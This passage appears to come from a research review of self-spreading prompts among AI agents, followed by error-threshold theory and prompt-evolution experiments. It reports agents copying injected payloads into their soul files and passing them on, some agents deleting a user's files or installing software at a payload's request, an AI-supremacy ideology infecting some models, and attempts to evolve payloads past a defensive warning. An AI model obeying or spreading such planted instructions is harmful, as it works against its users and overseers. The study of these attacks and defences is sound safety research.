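Two generations are too few to reveal a slow loss. Suppose one payload keeps 90 percent of its content per generation and another keeps 99 percent. After two generations they would retain 81 and 98 percent, but after ten, 35 and 90 percent. Luck also affected the choice of payloads, because the tests were small and each payload's score came from its best chain. For the action payloads, the researchers usually followed up with tests over five generations, with 20 encounters in each.

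The payloads that lasted tended to include instructions to copy at least part of the text exactly. The researchers compare them to quines, programs that print their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its soul file with the full payload. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often, and the payloads that succeeded with it travelled in extra files that agents shared word for word. The action payloads also relied on exact copying. Their infection rates dropped slightly in the second generation, mostly because the payloads were merged with the default file, and then stayed roughly constant.

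Exact copying here still depended on a model, because the sender had to write the payload into a message token by token and the recipient had to write it again into a file. Agents still left the action payloads unchanged more often than not, which suggests that a model can repeat a text of a few hundred words quite reliably when it does not refuse. However, badly damaged copies may have left no descendants, in which case the surviving copies overstate copying accuracy.

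Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the copying instructions to evolutionary pressure. The model that revised the payloads may also be partly responsible, since it read the failed conversations and proposed fixes. A capable model that saw a message fading could add such an instruction without selection among random variants. The experiments show that exact copying helps a payload last, but not how often ordinary copying errors would produce an instruction to copy exactly.

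### Twenty generations of changes

In a further test, the agents made the changes themselves. The researchers ran the four action payloads for 20 generations, with 20 encounters in each, and deleted everything except the soul file between sessions. They measured similarity as the proportion of a version's 6-grams (sequences of six consecutive words or tokens) that also appeared in the original.

All four payloads reached the last generation. Changed versions of the file-labelling and file-deletion payloads appeared but soon died out, so most surviving copies were identical to the originals. The software-installation payload settled into versions that kept only part of the original. Copies of the advert payload split into two groups, one that had diverged completely from the original and another that stayed closer but gradually changed.

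The researchers sorted the survivors into strains and tested how well each strain could infect fresh agents in 50 encounters. Some strains of the advert and installation payloads spread better than the originals. Their changes included softer commands and added explanations, and some versions contained a growing list of the agents that had carried them. A few versions of the advert invited later agents to revise the text rather than copy it exactly.

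This is the study's best evidence that useful changes can arise during transmission and be inherited, but it is still weak. With 50 encounters and an infection rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, and the best result among several strains is usually partly due to luck. A strain can also take over by chance when so few agents carry it from one generation to the next. A control chain in which the researchers picked the surviving agents at random would show how often that happens. One round of improvement also doesn't establish cumulative selection.

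### Storage, host model and harmful content

Agents passed on an action payload far more often when they stored it in their soul file. About 88 percent of infected agents had it there, and they infected the next agent in 55 percent of encounters. The other 12 percent had it only in other files and succeeded 17 percent of the time. Their system prompt did not contain the payload when the next session began, so most of their failures came from never trying to pass it on or trying too weakly. Across both groups, the infection rate was about 50 percent, so an average carrier would need to meet more than two fresh agents for the payload to spread. The AI welfare payload was an exception and could spread just as well through other files.

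Susceptibility also depended on the host model, the one running the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even when the researchers put one in its soul file, it refused to follow the instructions, removed them and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly resistant, though less so when its soul file was empty. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models were not reliably more resistant. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme. They had also developed most payloads on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so some of the other models' resistance may reflect payloads that suited them poorly.

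Openly harmful ideologies generally spread less well than benign ones. In the chains, Haiku never passed on an openly harmful ideology, but Gemini 3 Flash did. In the coding experiment, the AI supremacy payload infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those running on GPT-5.4, Haiku or Sonnet. Although Haiku resisted these ideologies, Haiku agents deleted a user's files when the payload presented this as routine tidying. Repeated attempts to make them pass on a payload for stealing secrets failed.

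Agents with empty soul files were also easier to infect than those with the default guidance. A coding task reduced the spread somewhat, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and failed to pass the message on. Giving agents a distinct personality did not reliably protect them. One agent instructed to talk like a pirate stayed in character while accepting the installation payload and agreeing to spread it.

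In most of the populations, all agents had the same host model and similar instructions, so a payload that suited one agent had a good chance of suiting the next. The researchers expect ideologies to be harder to preserve when a lineage passes between different models and users.

### The shape of the network

In the coding experiment, six agents shared a workspace for 30 turns each. One began with the payload and could only send messages, while the other five had programming tasks. An agent counted as infected only if it recorded clear support for the ideology in its final notes.

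When the first agent could message all the others, it did much of the spreading itself. In a second arrangement, it could message only one agent, which had to pass the idea to the remaining four. Infection was much lower there because the idea usually failed at the second step. The network's shape only partly explains this, because the researchers had selected these payloads in the fully connected network, where a text could score well by persuading its direct recipients even if they never persuaded anyone else. High infection in a well-connected group is therefore weak evidence that a text can keep spreading over many generations.

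### A warning that stopped the spread

The most effective protection was a short paragraph added to the default soul file. It described self-spreading ideas and instructed the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass the request on. The researchers used the first version a model wrote, without refining it. This paragraph completely stopped the action payloads in the chain tests. In many encounters, the agent with the warning also persuaded the infected agent to remove the payload from its file.

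They then tried to develop payloads that could get past the warning, using agents that ran on Haiku. They tested more than 150 candidates over 15 rounds of revision, and none spread beyond one generation. One version, which was much less explicit about spreading, infected the first new agent about 5 percent of the time.

The warning probably works so well because these payloads depend on explicit instructions to spread, and those instructions make them easy to recognise. Without the instructions, agents soon stop passing the message on. The result may not extend to texts that spread for other reasons, such as a seed that people share because they like the persona. The researchers also caution that a payload built to make a model disregard its system prompt might succeed where theirs failed.

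### The viral persona

Many of the payloads and infected agents had a similar style, whatever the subject. They referred to resonance, echoes and consciousness, used invented technical jargon, or described agents as "nodes" in a network moving toward a great unity. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this the "viral persona" and note that it resembles the personas Lopez found among ChatGPT users.

The style might recur because it helps texts spread, or because models tend to write that way when asked for a text that spreads. To find out, the researchers asked Kimi K2.5 for new payloads that had gone through no selection. They used the instructions from their main experiments for one set and reworded them for another to avoid suggesting the themes. A model then checked how many payloads contained each theme.

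| Theme | New payloads, original instructions | New payloads, reworded instructions | Payloads after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance and echoes | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Invented technical jargon | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Science-fiction nodes | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 45% | 14% |

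Most themes were about as common before selection as after it. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect on some of them, raising mentions of consciousness and persistence from 53 to 96 percent. Selection coincided with a sharp fall in mentions of convergence, but related payloads can share features simply because they descend from the same few ancestors.

Most other models produced the same themes. Science-fiction nodes appeared in 47 to 96 percent of the payloads written by Qwen, GLM, Mistral and Gemini models. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with nodes in 12 percent of its payloads and consciousness or persistence in 1 percent. These results fit Lopez's suspicion, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, that users who try to get spiral personas can do so fairly easily on almost any model. She thought GPT-4o was almost alone in producing them unprompted.

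The themes may still help a little. When a model rewrote the ideological payloads without them, they usually spread less well, especially the harmful ones. But rewriting can weaken a payload for other reasons. In the coding experiment, versions rewritten to keep some of the themes also did worse than the originals, though typically by less. Removing the themes, however, improved the payload on American dominance and made no consistent difference to the action payloads.

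In another test, the researchers measured how internal activity in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B, differed between themed payloads and plain versions of them. When they added each model's difference back into its activity while it played an agent with an ordinary interest such as gardening, the model became substantially more likely to message other agents. However, the themed payloads may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, which alone could explain the effect.

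A shared tendency among models therefore better explains why the style is so common, and selection is at most a secondary influence. This is another reason to think that the main themes of spiral personas mostly arose independently.

### Agents on a social network

The chains made transmission easy in some respects. The agents started in nearly empty workspaces, usually with nothing to do, and the software connected them directly to a partner. To test a less favourable setting, the researchers built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. There, an agent had to find the message among other posts, save it, and publish a post of its own in a later session.

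No ordinary payload infected a second agent there, even when the message was harmless. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and the unrelated posts they had read influenced their own versions so much that little of the original remained. The researchers had some success only when a program, instead of the agent, copied the text into the soul file. This method completed one generation about 60 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 percent on GPT-5.4, but it failed on Haiku. They did not test it over more generations.

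They also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. After removing a spam campaign that made up about half of them, they found that about 400 accounts had tried to spread something like a mind virus, in roughly 2,000 posts. Several of these messages looked successful at first because similar posts appeared many times. In the most prominent case, seven accounts with closely matched schedules had written most of the posts. A few other agents joined in, but activity faded soon after the seven stopped, so the message had probably never got past its first generation.

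An invented religion did slightly better, and some posting about it continued after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also popular among people, who may have told their agents to take part. The researchers searched for related posts by shared links, repeated phrases and overall similarity, so they could have missed a lineage in which the message was thoroughly reworded.

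## The error threshold: how much copying error selection can tolerate

In the agent chains, some payloads lost their ideology and kept spreading, but nothing rewarded an agent for keeping the ideology. When people prefer one version of a text, selection works against copying errors, because damaged copies get copied less often. But above a certain error rate, called the error threshold, errors destroy the favoured version faster than selection can multiply it. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived the threshold in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules might have evolved.

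### Eigen's condition

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce the problem to two types. Suppose a favoured seed leaves s copies for every copy that a rival leaves. A fraction Q of its copies keep whatever makes it successful. The rest become rivals, and rivals never turn back. If we ignore any further damage to the rivals, the favoured seed persists only if

sQ > 1

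If people copy a favoured seed twice as often as its rivals (s = 2) and Q is 0.6, the seed leaves 1.2 favoured copies for each copy a rival leaves, so it survives. If Q is 0.4, it leaves only 0.8, and its share of the population shrinks toward zero despite that advantage.

Eigen's contribution was to relate Q to length. Suppose the text has L essential units, such as words, and each copy gets each unit right with probability q, independently of the others. All the units survive with probability q^L, so the condition becomes

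s × q^L > 1

If we write μ for the error rate, 1 − q, and take logarithms, we get a limit on length:

L < ln(s) / −ln(1 − μ) ≈ ln(s) / μ

The approximation holds when μ is small. Doubling the essential length halves the error rate that selection can tolerate. The tolerable error rate grows with the logarithm of s, so each further increase in s helps less. Raising s from 1.1 to 2 increases the tolerable rate about sevenfold, but raising it from 2 to 10 only about triples it. The table gives the highest tolerable error rate per unit.

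| Essential units (L) | s = 1.1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 13% | 37% |
| 50 | 0.19% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 0.35% | 1.1% |

For early life, the limit led to a paradox. Molecules that copied themselves without proofreading would have made one error in every 100 to 1,000 units, which would have limited their length to roughly the same range, according to *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026). As Frank explains, such a short sequence could not hold the instructions for the enzymes that correct errors, and without those enzymes it could not grow longer. Prompts avoid this paradox because any user can paste a text exactly, so a prompt doesn't have to encode its own copying machinery.

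### The balance of selection and transmission

Frank treats the threshold as one case of the balance between selection and transmission. The Price equation shows how this works for the two types of seed. Score each favoured seed as 1 and each rival as 0, so that the average score is the favoured seed's share of the population, p. The two terms are then

selection: Cov(w, z) = p(1 − p)(s − 1)

transmission: E(wΔz) = −ps(1 − Q)

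When the favoured seed is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, and selection outweighs the loss if s − 1 is greater than s(1 − Q). This simplifies to sQ > 1, which is Eigen's condition. Setting the sum of the two terms to zero also gives the share at which the favoured seed settles:

p = (sQ − 1) / (s − 1)

With s at 2, the favoured seed makes up 80 percent of the population if Q is 0.9 and 20 percent if Q is 0.6, and it disappears if Q is 0.5 or less. The decline is gradual, and when Q is just above 0.5, nearly every text in circulation is a damaged version of the seed. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) derives the threshold from the same kind of balance, using fitness itself as the trait.

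The error threshold also sets a minimum heritability. Each offspring of a favoured parent is favoured with probability Q, and a rival's offspring never are, so the slope b of the regression of offspring on parent equals Q. The favoured seed therefore persists only if b is greater than 1/s.

Frank's formula for the threshold is nμs < 1, where n is the length, μ is the error rate and s is the harm done by each error. This report writes it as Lμh < 1, with L for length and h for harm, to avoid giving s two meanings. Frank sets the highest possible fitness at 1, and Lμh is the average fitness a copy loses to new errors. In a 200-word text where each error removes a tenth of the fitness, μ must stay below 5 percent. If a single error removes all of it, the limit is 0.5 percent.

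The two formulas seem to disagree about harmful errors. In Eigen's, the favoured text is easier to keep when errors do more damage to its copies, while in Frank's, more damaging errors lower the limit. They differ because Eigen's condition is about whether the favoured text can outcompete its damaged copies, which is easier when the copies are worse. Frank's rough formula is about whether errors use up all the available fitness, which is closer to a condition for the whole population to collapse.

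### Words, ideas and exact copies

How much copying error a seed can tolerate depends on how much of it must survive. If a seed leaves twice as many copies as its rivals and needs all of its 200 words, its error rate must stay below about 0.35 percent per word, or an average of less than one wrong word per copy. A free paraphrase changes far more. Even if it altered only 30 percent of the words, the chance that all 200 survived would be about 1 in 10^31, which no preference among users could offset. Instructed repetition could stay within the limit. At 99.9 percent accuracy per word, selection could keep a seed of up to about 690 words with the same twofold advantage.

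Now suppose that only five ideas matter and that each survives a rewrite with probability 0.9. All five survive 59 percent of the time, so the favoured version persists only if s exceeds 1.69. With s at 1.7, it would make up about half a percent of the population. Its share would be 18 percent with s at 2 and 39 percent with s at 3.

In practice, users paste some copies and have a model rewrite others. If a fraction v of copies is verbatim and every rewrite loses the text, the condition becomes

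s × v > 1

Length no longer affects whether a seed persists. A seed with an advantage s of 2 persists if users paste more than half of its copies, whether it has 20 words or 2,000. If users paste a fraction v of copies and rewrites succeed with probability f, the seed persists when s[v + (1 − v)f] > 1. If users paste 30 percent of copies and rewrites keep the five ideas 59 percent of the time, an advantage of about 1.4 is enough.

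The error threshold looks much less strict if we count ideas instead of words, which is an example of the grain problem. If people share a seed because of one odd ten-word phrase, the calculation has to use the rate at which that phrase survives copying.

### Losing the favoured version and dying out

A population that crosses the error threshold can keep growing. Bull and colleagues distinguish the threshold from extinction, which happens when even the best type leaves fewer than one copy of itself on average. A text that spreads from agent to agent goes extinct when the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infection is below 1 for every version.

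Suppose a favoured seed leaves 3 copies and its rivals leave 1.5, so that s is 2. If Q is 0.4, the favoured seed leaves only 1.2 favoured copies, so its share falls toward zero because its rivals multiply faster, though the texts as a whole keep spreading. In a less active forum, the seed might leave 1.2 copies and its rivals 0.6. Everything then dies out once Q falls below 0.83, well before it reaches the error threshold of 0.5. Which limit comes first depends on how much the texts spread.

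Virologists have often confused crossing the error threshold with extinction. Some drugs eliminate viruses by raising their mutation rate. Researchers had attributed this to the error threshold, but Bull and colleagues argue that it is ordinary extinction. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* supports this view, describing the loss of the favoured type as an evolutionary process and extinction as a demographic one.

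Public posts make extinction less likely. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin* points out that a bacterium disappears when it divides into two, whereas a molecule that serves as a template remains and can be copied again. When nothing destroys the templates, its model has no extinction threshold. A seed on a public page also remains after people copy it. But this persistence does not change the error threshold if rivals' posts last equally long, because it then helps both types equally.

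Biologists have also disagreed about whether the threshold exists when some errors are fatal. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, argued that it does not, because copies that cannot reproduce never compete with the favoured version, so some favoured copies always remain in an infinitely large population held at a fixed size. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that Wilke had relied on a proof in which each type can mutate only to its neighbours in a single chain. They allowed several changes at once in a sequence of many units and found that a threshold remained unless almost all mutants could not survive. By their formula, if the best version of a 200-unit sequence is 10 percent fitter than versions with one error, the threshold vanishes only when fewer than about 0.6 percent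 of mutants can survive.

Damage to a seed is probably rarely fatal in this sense. The model supplies most of a persona's behaviour, so a seed that has lost its best feature may still produce something people share. Prompts should therefore have many weaker competitors of the kind that make an error threshold possible.

### Changes that do no harm

Eigen's condition treats every change as a loss, but many changes to a prompt are neutral. Biologists therefore distinguish the genotypic threshold, for keeping an exact sequence, from the phenotypic threshold, for keeping what the sequence does. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, derived the second. If a fraction λ of single changes is harmless, a unit keeps its function with probability q + (1 − q)λ, and the maximum length becomes

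L = ln(s) / −ln(q + (1 − q)λ) ≈ ln(s) / (μ(1 − λ))

When λ is 0, this is Eigen's limit. For a 200-word seed with s at 2, raising λ, the share of single changes that are harmless, from 0 to 95 percent raises the tolerable error rate from 0.35 percent to about 7 percent per word.

Takeuchi and colleagues checked the formula by simulating 10,000 RNA molecules, each 76 units long. RNA folds into a shape, and molecules with the target shape reproduced ten times as fast as the others. The formula predicted an error threshold of 5 percent per unit, and the simulated populations lost the target shape at error rates between 4.5 and 4.8 percent. During the runs, the share of harmless changes in the fittest molecules rose from 31 to about 40 percent because selection favoured sequences that tolerate errors, and this raised the threshold.

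An earlier formula implied that a moderate share of harmless changes could remove the limit. Takeuchi and colleagues explain that it did not account for how many changes occur in each copy near the threshold. The number of changes matters even more for paraphrase, which can replace a hundred words at once. If each replacement has a 95 percent chance of being harmless, all hundred are harmless only 0.6 percent of the time.

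That calculation assumes that changes don't interact. In the RNA sequence that Takeuchi and colleagues examined, combining five individually harmless changes destroyed the shape 35 percent of the time. Their formula still worked because copies with five harmless changes and no harmful one were rare. Paraphrase might produce such combinations constantly, since it tends to replace words with near-synonyms. Ten slightly plainer words could flatten a persona's style even if none would alone. But a model generates replacements that fit together, so a good paraphrase may preserve more than independent changes would.

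In *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) found that the share of single changes that were harmless predicted very well the overall share of harmless variants in RNA. For prompts, testing whole rewrites would be safer than changing one word at a time and extrapolating.

### Survival of the flattest

When copying is poor, a less attractive text can win because it is harder to damage. Suppose people make 2 copies of an elaborate seed for every 1.3 of a plain one. With perfect copying, the elaborate seed would win. But if 40 percent of the elaborate seed's copies still work as intended, compared with 90 percent of the plain seed's, the elaborate seed leaves 0.8 working copies for every 1.17 of the plain one, and the plain seed takes over.

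Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". The name comes from a picture in which height is fitness and neighbouring points are sequences that differ by one change. A text on a narrow peak loses most of its fitness after a small change, while a text on a broad, flat one loses little. According to Wilke, simulations with self-copying computer programs have shown the effect in populations as small as 250.

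Length is one source of fragility. If two texts have L₁ and L₂ essential units, and the longer one has an s-fold advantage, the shorter one wins once the error rate per unit exceeds about ln(s)/(L₁ − L₂). Bull and colleagues apply this reasoning to two types of RNA molecule that do the same chemical job, one with about 70 essential units and the other with about 40. A 10 percent advantage would protect the longer type only up to an error rate of about 0.3 percent per unit, and a 50 percent advantage up to about 1 percent.

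Frequent rewriting should therefore favour seeds that are short and easy to restate. Frequent pasting removes that pressure, so long seeds with precise wording can compete. An instruction that gets people or agents to copy a seed exactly can also protect it, as happened with the payloads that lasted in the agent chains. Such an instruction could spread even if it made the text slightly less appealing.

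### Small populations and Muller's ratchet

Eigen's derivation assumes a very large population. In a small one, the best version can disappear by chance even when the error rate is below the threshold. Suppose 100 versions of a seed are in circulation and two are undamaged. If each leaves one undamaged copy on average, with the number varying at random, the chance that neither leaves any is about 14 percent. The best remaining version then has a flaw, and it can later be lost in the same way. This stepwise loss is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

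Wilke points out that an infinite population would have no ratchet but would still have an error threshold. In the ratchet, which operates below the threshold, bad luck removes the undamaged version even though selection favours it. Above the threshold, selection favours the damaged versions, so the undamaged version is lost much faster.

Musso and Feverati (2011), in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, studied the error threshold using small evolving programs. If nothing can recreate the best type, a finite population always loses it eventually, but the expected time until that loss grows by several orders of magnitude as the error rate falls below the threshold. In a forum with a few hundred active texts, an error rate above the threshold might therefore mean losing the best seed in weeks instead of years.

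The ratchet also requires that nobody can return to an earlier version, so restoring a saved original reverses it completely. Merging texts is less reliable. Bull and colleagues report that mixing genes between individuals can cause the favoured type to be lost at a lower error rate, because almost every partner is damaged near the threshold. A user who merges a good seed with a randomly chosen one would run a similar risk.

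### When the model rebuilds the favoured text

The derivation also assumes that rivals never turn back into the favoured version. This is nearly true for long random sequences but may be false for prompts, because a model's rewrites move toward an attractor, and the favoured version may be close to it.

Suppose a rewritten rival becomes the favoured version with probability r. With s at 2 and Q at 0.4, the favoured version is above its error threshold and should disappear. If r is 0.3, it instead settles at about 35 percent of the population. Selection adds little to this share, which would be 33 percent without it. If r is 0.001, the share is about half a percent.

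Once r is above zero, the favoured version never disappears completely, so there is no strict threshold. Bull and colleagues show that when r is tiny, the population behaves almost as though there were one. In the simulations in *Phenotypic effect of mutations in evolving populations of RNA molecules*, for example, populations of 1,000 short molecules above the threshold sometimes produced the target shape by chance but quickly lost it again. A strong attractor, by contrast, recreates the form in every generation, which makes it look stable.

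This stability is weak evidence of inheritance. In the example with r at 0.3, favoured parents have favoured offspring 40 percent of the time and rivals do 30 percent of the time, so b is only 0.1. The spiral personas' shared themes could therefore survive very inaccurate copying, and their survival doesn't show that seeds are below an error threshold. The threshold still applies to a quirk that distinguishes one lineage from the rest, because rivals don't also produce it.

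### Uneven errors, several peaks and changing length

Copying errors in text tend to cluster, which makes the q^L formula underestimate Q. If copies average one error each and the errors are independent, about 37 percent of copies are perfect, and a text that needs every word requires s above 2.7. If the same errors come ten at a time in one copy out of ten, 90 percent are perfect and an s of 1.12 is enough. The formula can also overestimate Q. For example, a model that always drops the one phrase responsible for a seed's success has a low average error rate, but its Q is zero. Testing whole copies measures Q directly and avoids both problems.

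Wilke notes that most of the theory assumes a single best sequence, with all the others equally inferior. Bull and colleagues modeled a 40-unit sequence with several levels of fitness. As the error rate rose, the population dropped to a lower level and then to another, skipping a level that was too narrow to hold. A seed could similarly have one threshold for its exact phrasing, a higher one for its instructions and an even higher one for its general theme.

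Fitness also changes as a text becomes common. People may tire of a seed they have seen many times, or copy it because it is popular. Wilke warns that the standard conclusions don't apply when fitness depends on the mix of types in the population, but Musso and Feverati's model of this kind still gives a simple threshold. Programs compete in pairs, and each winner leaves two copies. When the best type is rare, it wins nearly all its contests but can at most double, so it persists only if more than half its copies keep its performance.

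The researchers started with 300 minimal Turing machines, very simple abstract computers, and rewarded them for reproducing part of the binary expansion of pi. The machines' programs could change in length, and any instructions they gained did nothing until a mutation activated them. Over 3,740 runs of 50,000 generations, the amount of active code seldom exceeded the limit set by the error rate. At high error rates it approached the limit early, and performance then levelled off. Performance was best at an intermediate rate because very low rates produced too little variation. Seeds might likewise gain useful instructions until rewriting destroyed them as fast as users added them.

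### Measuring a threshold for prompts

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of an error threshold for prompts. The closest experiments, in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, used models that copy and mutate their own weights, and some populations of these models melted down. Evidence from biology was also thin when Bull and colleagues reviewed it in 2005, and they knew of no experiment that had demonstrated a threshold.

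Prompts are easier to work with than viruses because software can control how often each text is rewritten. A researcher could start with 500 texts, some with a feature that makes the persona more attractive and some without it. In each generation, a program would run every text in several new conversations to check for the feature. It would then make two copies of each text that has the feature and one of each text that doesn't, which keeps s fixed at 2, and randomly keep 500 of the copies. Before these enter the next generation, a model would rewrite a set fraction of them and the program would paste the rest unchanged.

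The researcher should first measure how often a single rewrite keeps the feature, so that the prediction is fixed in advance. The table shows the predicted share of texts with the feature once the population settles, if a rewrite keeps the feature 20 percent of the time and never adds it to a text without it. The table also includes a second set of runs with s at 4.

| Copies rewritten | Share with the feature, s = 2 | Share with the feature, s = 4 |
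|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 36% | 57% |
| 60% | 4% | 36% |
| 80% | 0% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The feature should disappear when rewriting exceeds about 63 percent with s at 2, and about 94 percent with s at 4. As rewriting increases, the feature's share falls steadily to zero and stays there, so the threshold appears as a sharp bend in the curve. The time until the feature disappears should also shorten abruptly near the threshold. Runs should settle at the same share whether the feature starts out common or rare. Near the threshold they will take longer to settle, and chance may eliminate the feature first.

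The experiment needs control runs that copy texts without regard to the feature, as in the chains without selection that Gurkan and colleagues ran. If the feature remains common in these runs, the model is recreating it. Another set of runs should let the population grow or shrink, with each text's success determining how many copies it leaves, to distinguish loss of the feature from extinction of the population. Each rewriting rate also needs many independent runs.

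Bull and colleagues list other processes that can look like a threshold. Damaged versions can take over by chance, a higher error rate can help a population find something better, and the treatment can change which types do well. Starting with both known types makes these processes easier to detect. The researcher should also retest the surviving texts. Like the simulated RNA, they may have become easier to rewrite without damage, which would move the threshold during the experiment.

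A second experiment could test Eigen's prediction about length. Software would replace words at random, at a fixed rate, in seeds that need 10, 20 or 40 particular words to work. The tolerable error rate should roughly halve each time the number of required words doubles. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) derives the same inverse relationship for genomes. If the relationship held for random replacements but failed when a model rewrote the texts, the likely causes would be clustered errors, harmless paraphrase or an attractor. The control runs without selection would help to identify an attractor.

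## Selection experiments on prompts and on copying accuracy

Nobody has yet run those threshold experiments, but researchers have put prompts under selection in other ways, using a model to rewrite them. They have also run experiments in which small models copy themselves and their copying accuracy can evolve.

### Prompts competing in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues created populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for simulated money. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the software removed it, and Claude made a replacement by rewriting the prompt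 of one of the five most profitable survivors.

The accuracy market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The token market charged one unit for every token an agent wrote and paid the same for right and wrong answers, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. In a neutral condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Each condition had ten runs.

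| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations, while those in the token market included instructions to show no working. One token-market prompt contained the phrase "You are a silent calculator". Claude can rarely multiply such large numbers without writing out the steps, so accuracy in the token market collapsed, even though payments there did not depend on it. Across all 1,751 prompts, agents that wrote more were usually more accurate (the correlation was 0.82), so selecting for short answers also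 selected for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell the agents or the rewriting model how the payments worked and gave them no feedback, so no agent could have been aiming for profit.

### Why the neutral condition matters

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points, even though the rewriting instruction asked for variation without naming a goal. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs (p = 0.12), but it was large enough to suggest a transmission bias. Claude may tend to add instructions that encourage careful working. Without the neutral runs, a reader might have credited selection with the whole 57-point rise in the accuracy market.

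The neutral runs also used the same questions as the market runs, so comparing the conditions in the last round removes any rise in accuracy caused by easier questions. In that comparison, selection raised accuracy in the accuracy market and lowered both accuracy and token use in the token market. Token use rose in the accuracy market, but it was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition, so selection may not have caused the rise.

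Subtracting the neutral change from the market change would give only a rough estimate of the effect of selection, because the two conditions had different amounts of rewriting. The published counts imply 48 replacements in each neutral run but only about 19 in an average run of the accuracy market. The neutral condition therefore probably overstates the bias in that market.

Chance alone removed about two thirds of the founding lineages in the neutral runs, so a lineage outlasting most of its rivals is weak evidence of selection. The token market provides much stronger evidence because every final agent descended from a single founder in eight of its ten runs. This never happened in the neutral runs.

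The results imply that rewritten prompts inherited something from their parents, but they do not give an estimate of the slope b. Part of the change needed no inheritance through rewriting, because an agent that stays solvent keeps its prompt word for word, so a population could improve just by keeping its good prompts and replacing the bad ones with random new ones. This cannot explain the whole result. If the 19 or so replacements in the accuracy market had been no better on average than the 20 original prompts, even the best 20 of those 39 would have averaged at most about 71 percent. The replacements must have been better than the originals, whether through inheritance, Claude's bias or both. In the token market, the apparent bias was toward longer answers, so inheritance from terse parents is the more natural explanation.

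The neutral condition, where all 480 replacements had randomly chosen parents, would give the best estimate of b. The scores would be noisy because the average agent in that condition answered only about seven questions, and noise flattens the slope.

The 25 rounds also amounted to far fewer than 25 generations. The accuracy market replaced its population about once, and the other two conditions did so about two and a half times, so most of the final prompts were probably only a few rewrites away from the original. The experiment shows that selection can quickly move a population of prompts in either direction, but it was too short to show improvements building on one another.

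### Prompt optimisers

Engineers have used evolution to improve prompts for several years. An early example, *EvoPrompt* (2023), used a language model to vary prompts within two standard evolutionary algorithms and reported better results than human-written prompts on 31 datasets. Another early example, *Promptbreeder* (2023), also evolved the instructions that told the model how to rewrite prompts, but its scoring method stayed fixed.

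*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used successor. The program picks a stored prompt as the parent and runs it on a few tasks. It shows a model the transcripts, the scores and any comments, such as error messages, and the model writes a revised prompt. The program runs the revision on the same tasks. If the revision scores higher than its parent, the program stores it with a record of its ancestry and tests it on a larger set of tasks. Otherwise, the program discards it.

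The program finds the prompts that do best on at least one task, removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and draws the next parent from the rest. In tests on four sets of tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always breeding from the prompt with the highest average. In the example from Agrawal and colleagues, the simpler method found one improvement and then used up its budget trying to refine it.

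Keeping variety is a practical problem for such programs. *Evolutionary thoughts* (2025) reports that mutations made by a language model tended to make a population of programs less diverse, so its method used the model to mutate fewer individuals. Other designs use stronger selection. The method in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) mutates only the best-scoring prompt, though a separate step combines the strengths of several parents.

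### Taking inheritance away

A model might write an equally good prompt if it made as many attempts from scratch, so a rising score does not prove that an optimiser needs inheritance. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in *Lineage Is Memory* with 1,750 runs on prompts and short programs. In some runs, the model always revised the best version so far. In others, it started from the original every time, and the software kept the best attempt. Both methods had the same limit on how many versions they could test. The contrast is close to Dawkins's distinction between cumulative and single-step selection.

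Accuracy averaged 91 percent over seven tasks when the model revised the best version of the prompt, and 67 percent when it revised the original each time. The advantage was 33 points on the five tasks where the original left out rules or names that the model had to learn from feedback. It was almost zero on the other two, which the model could already do well. Using a larger model to write the revisions gave no clear benefit.

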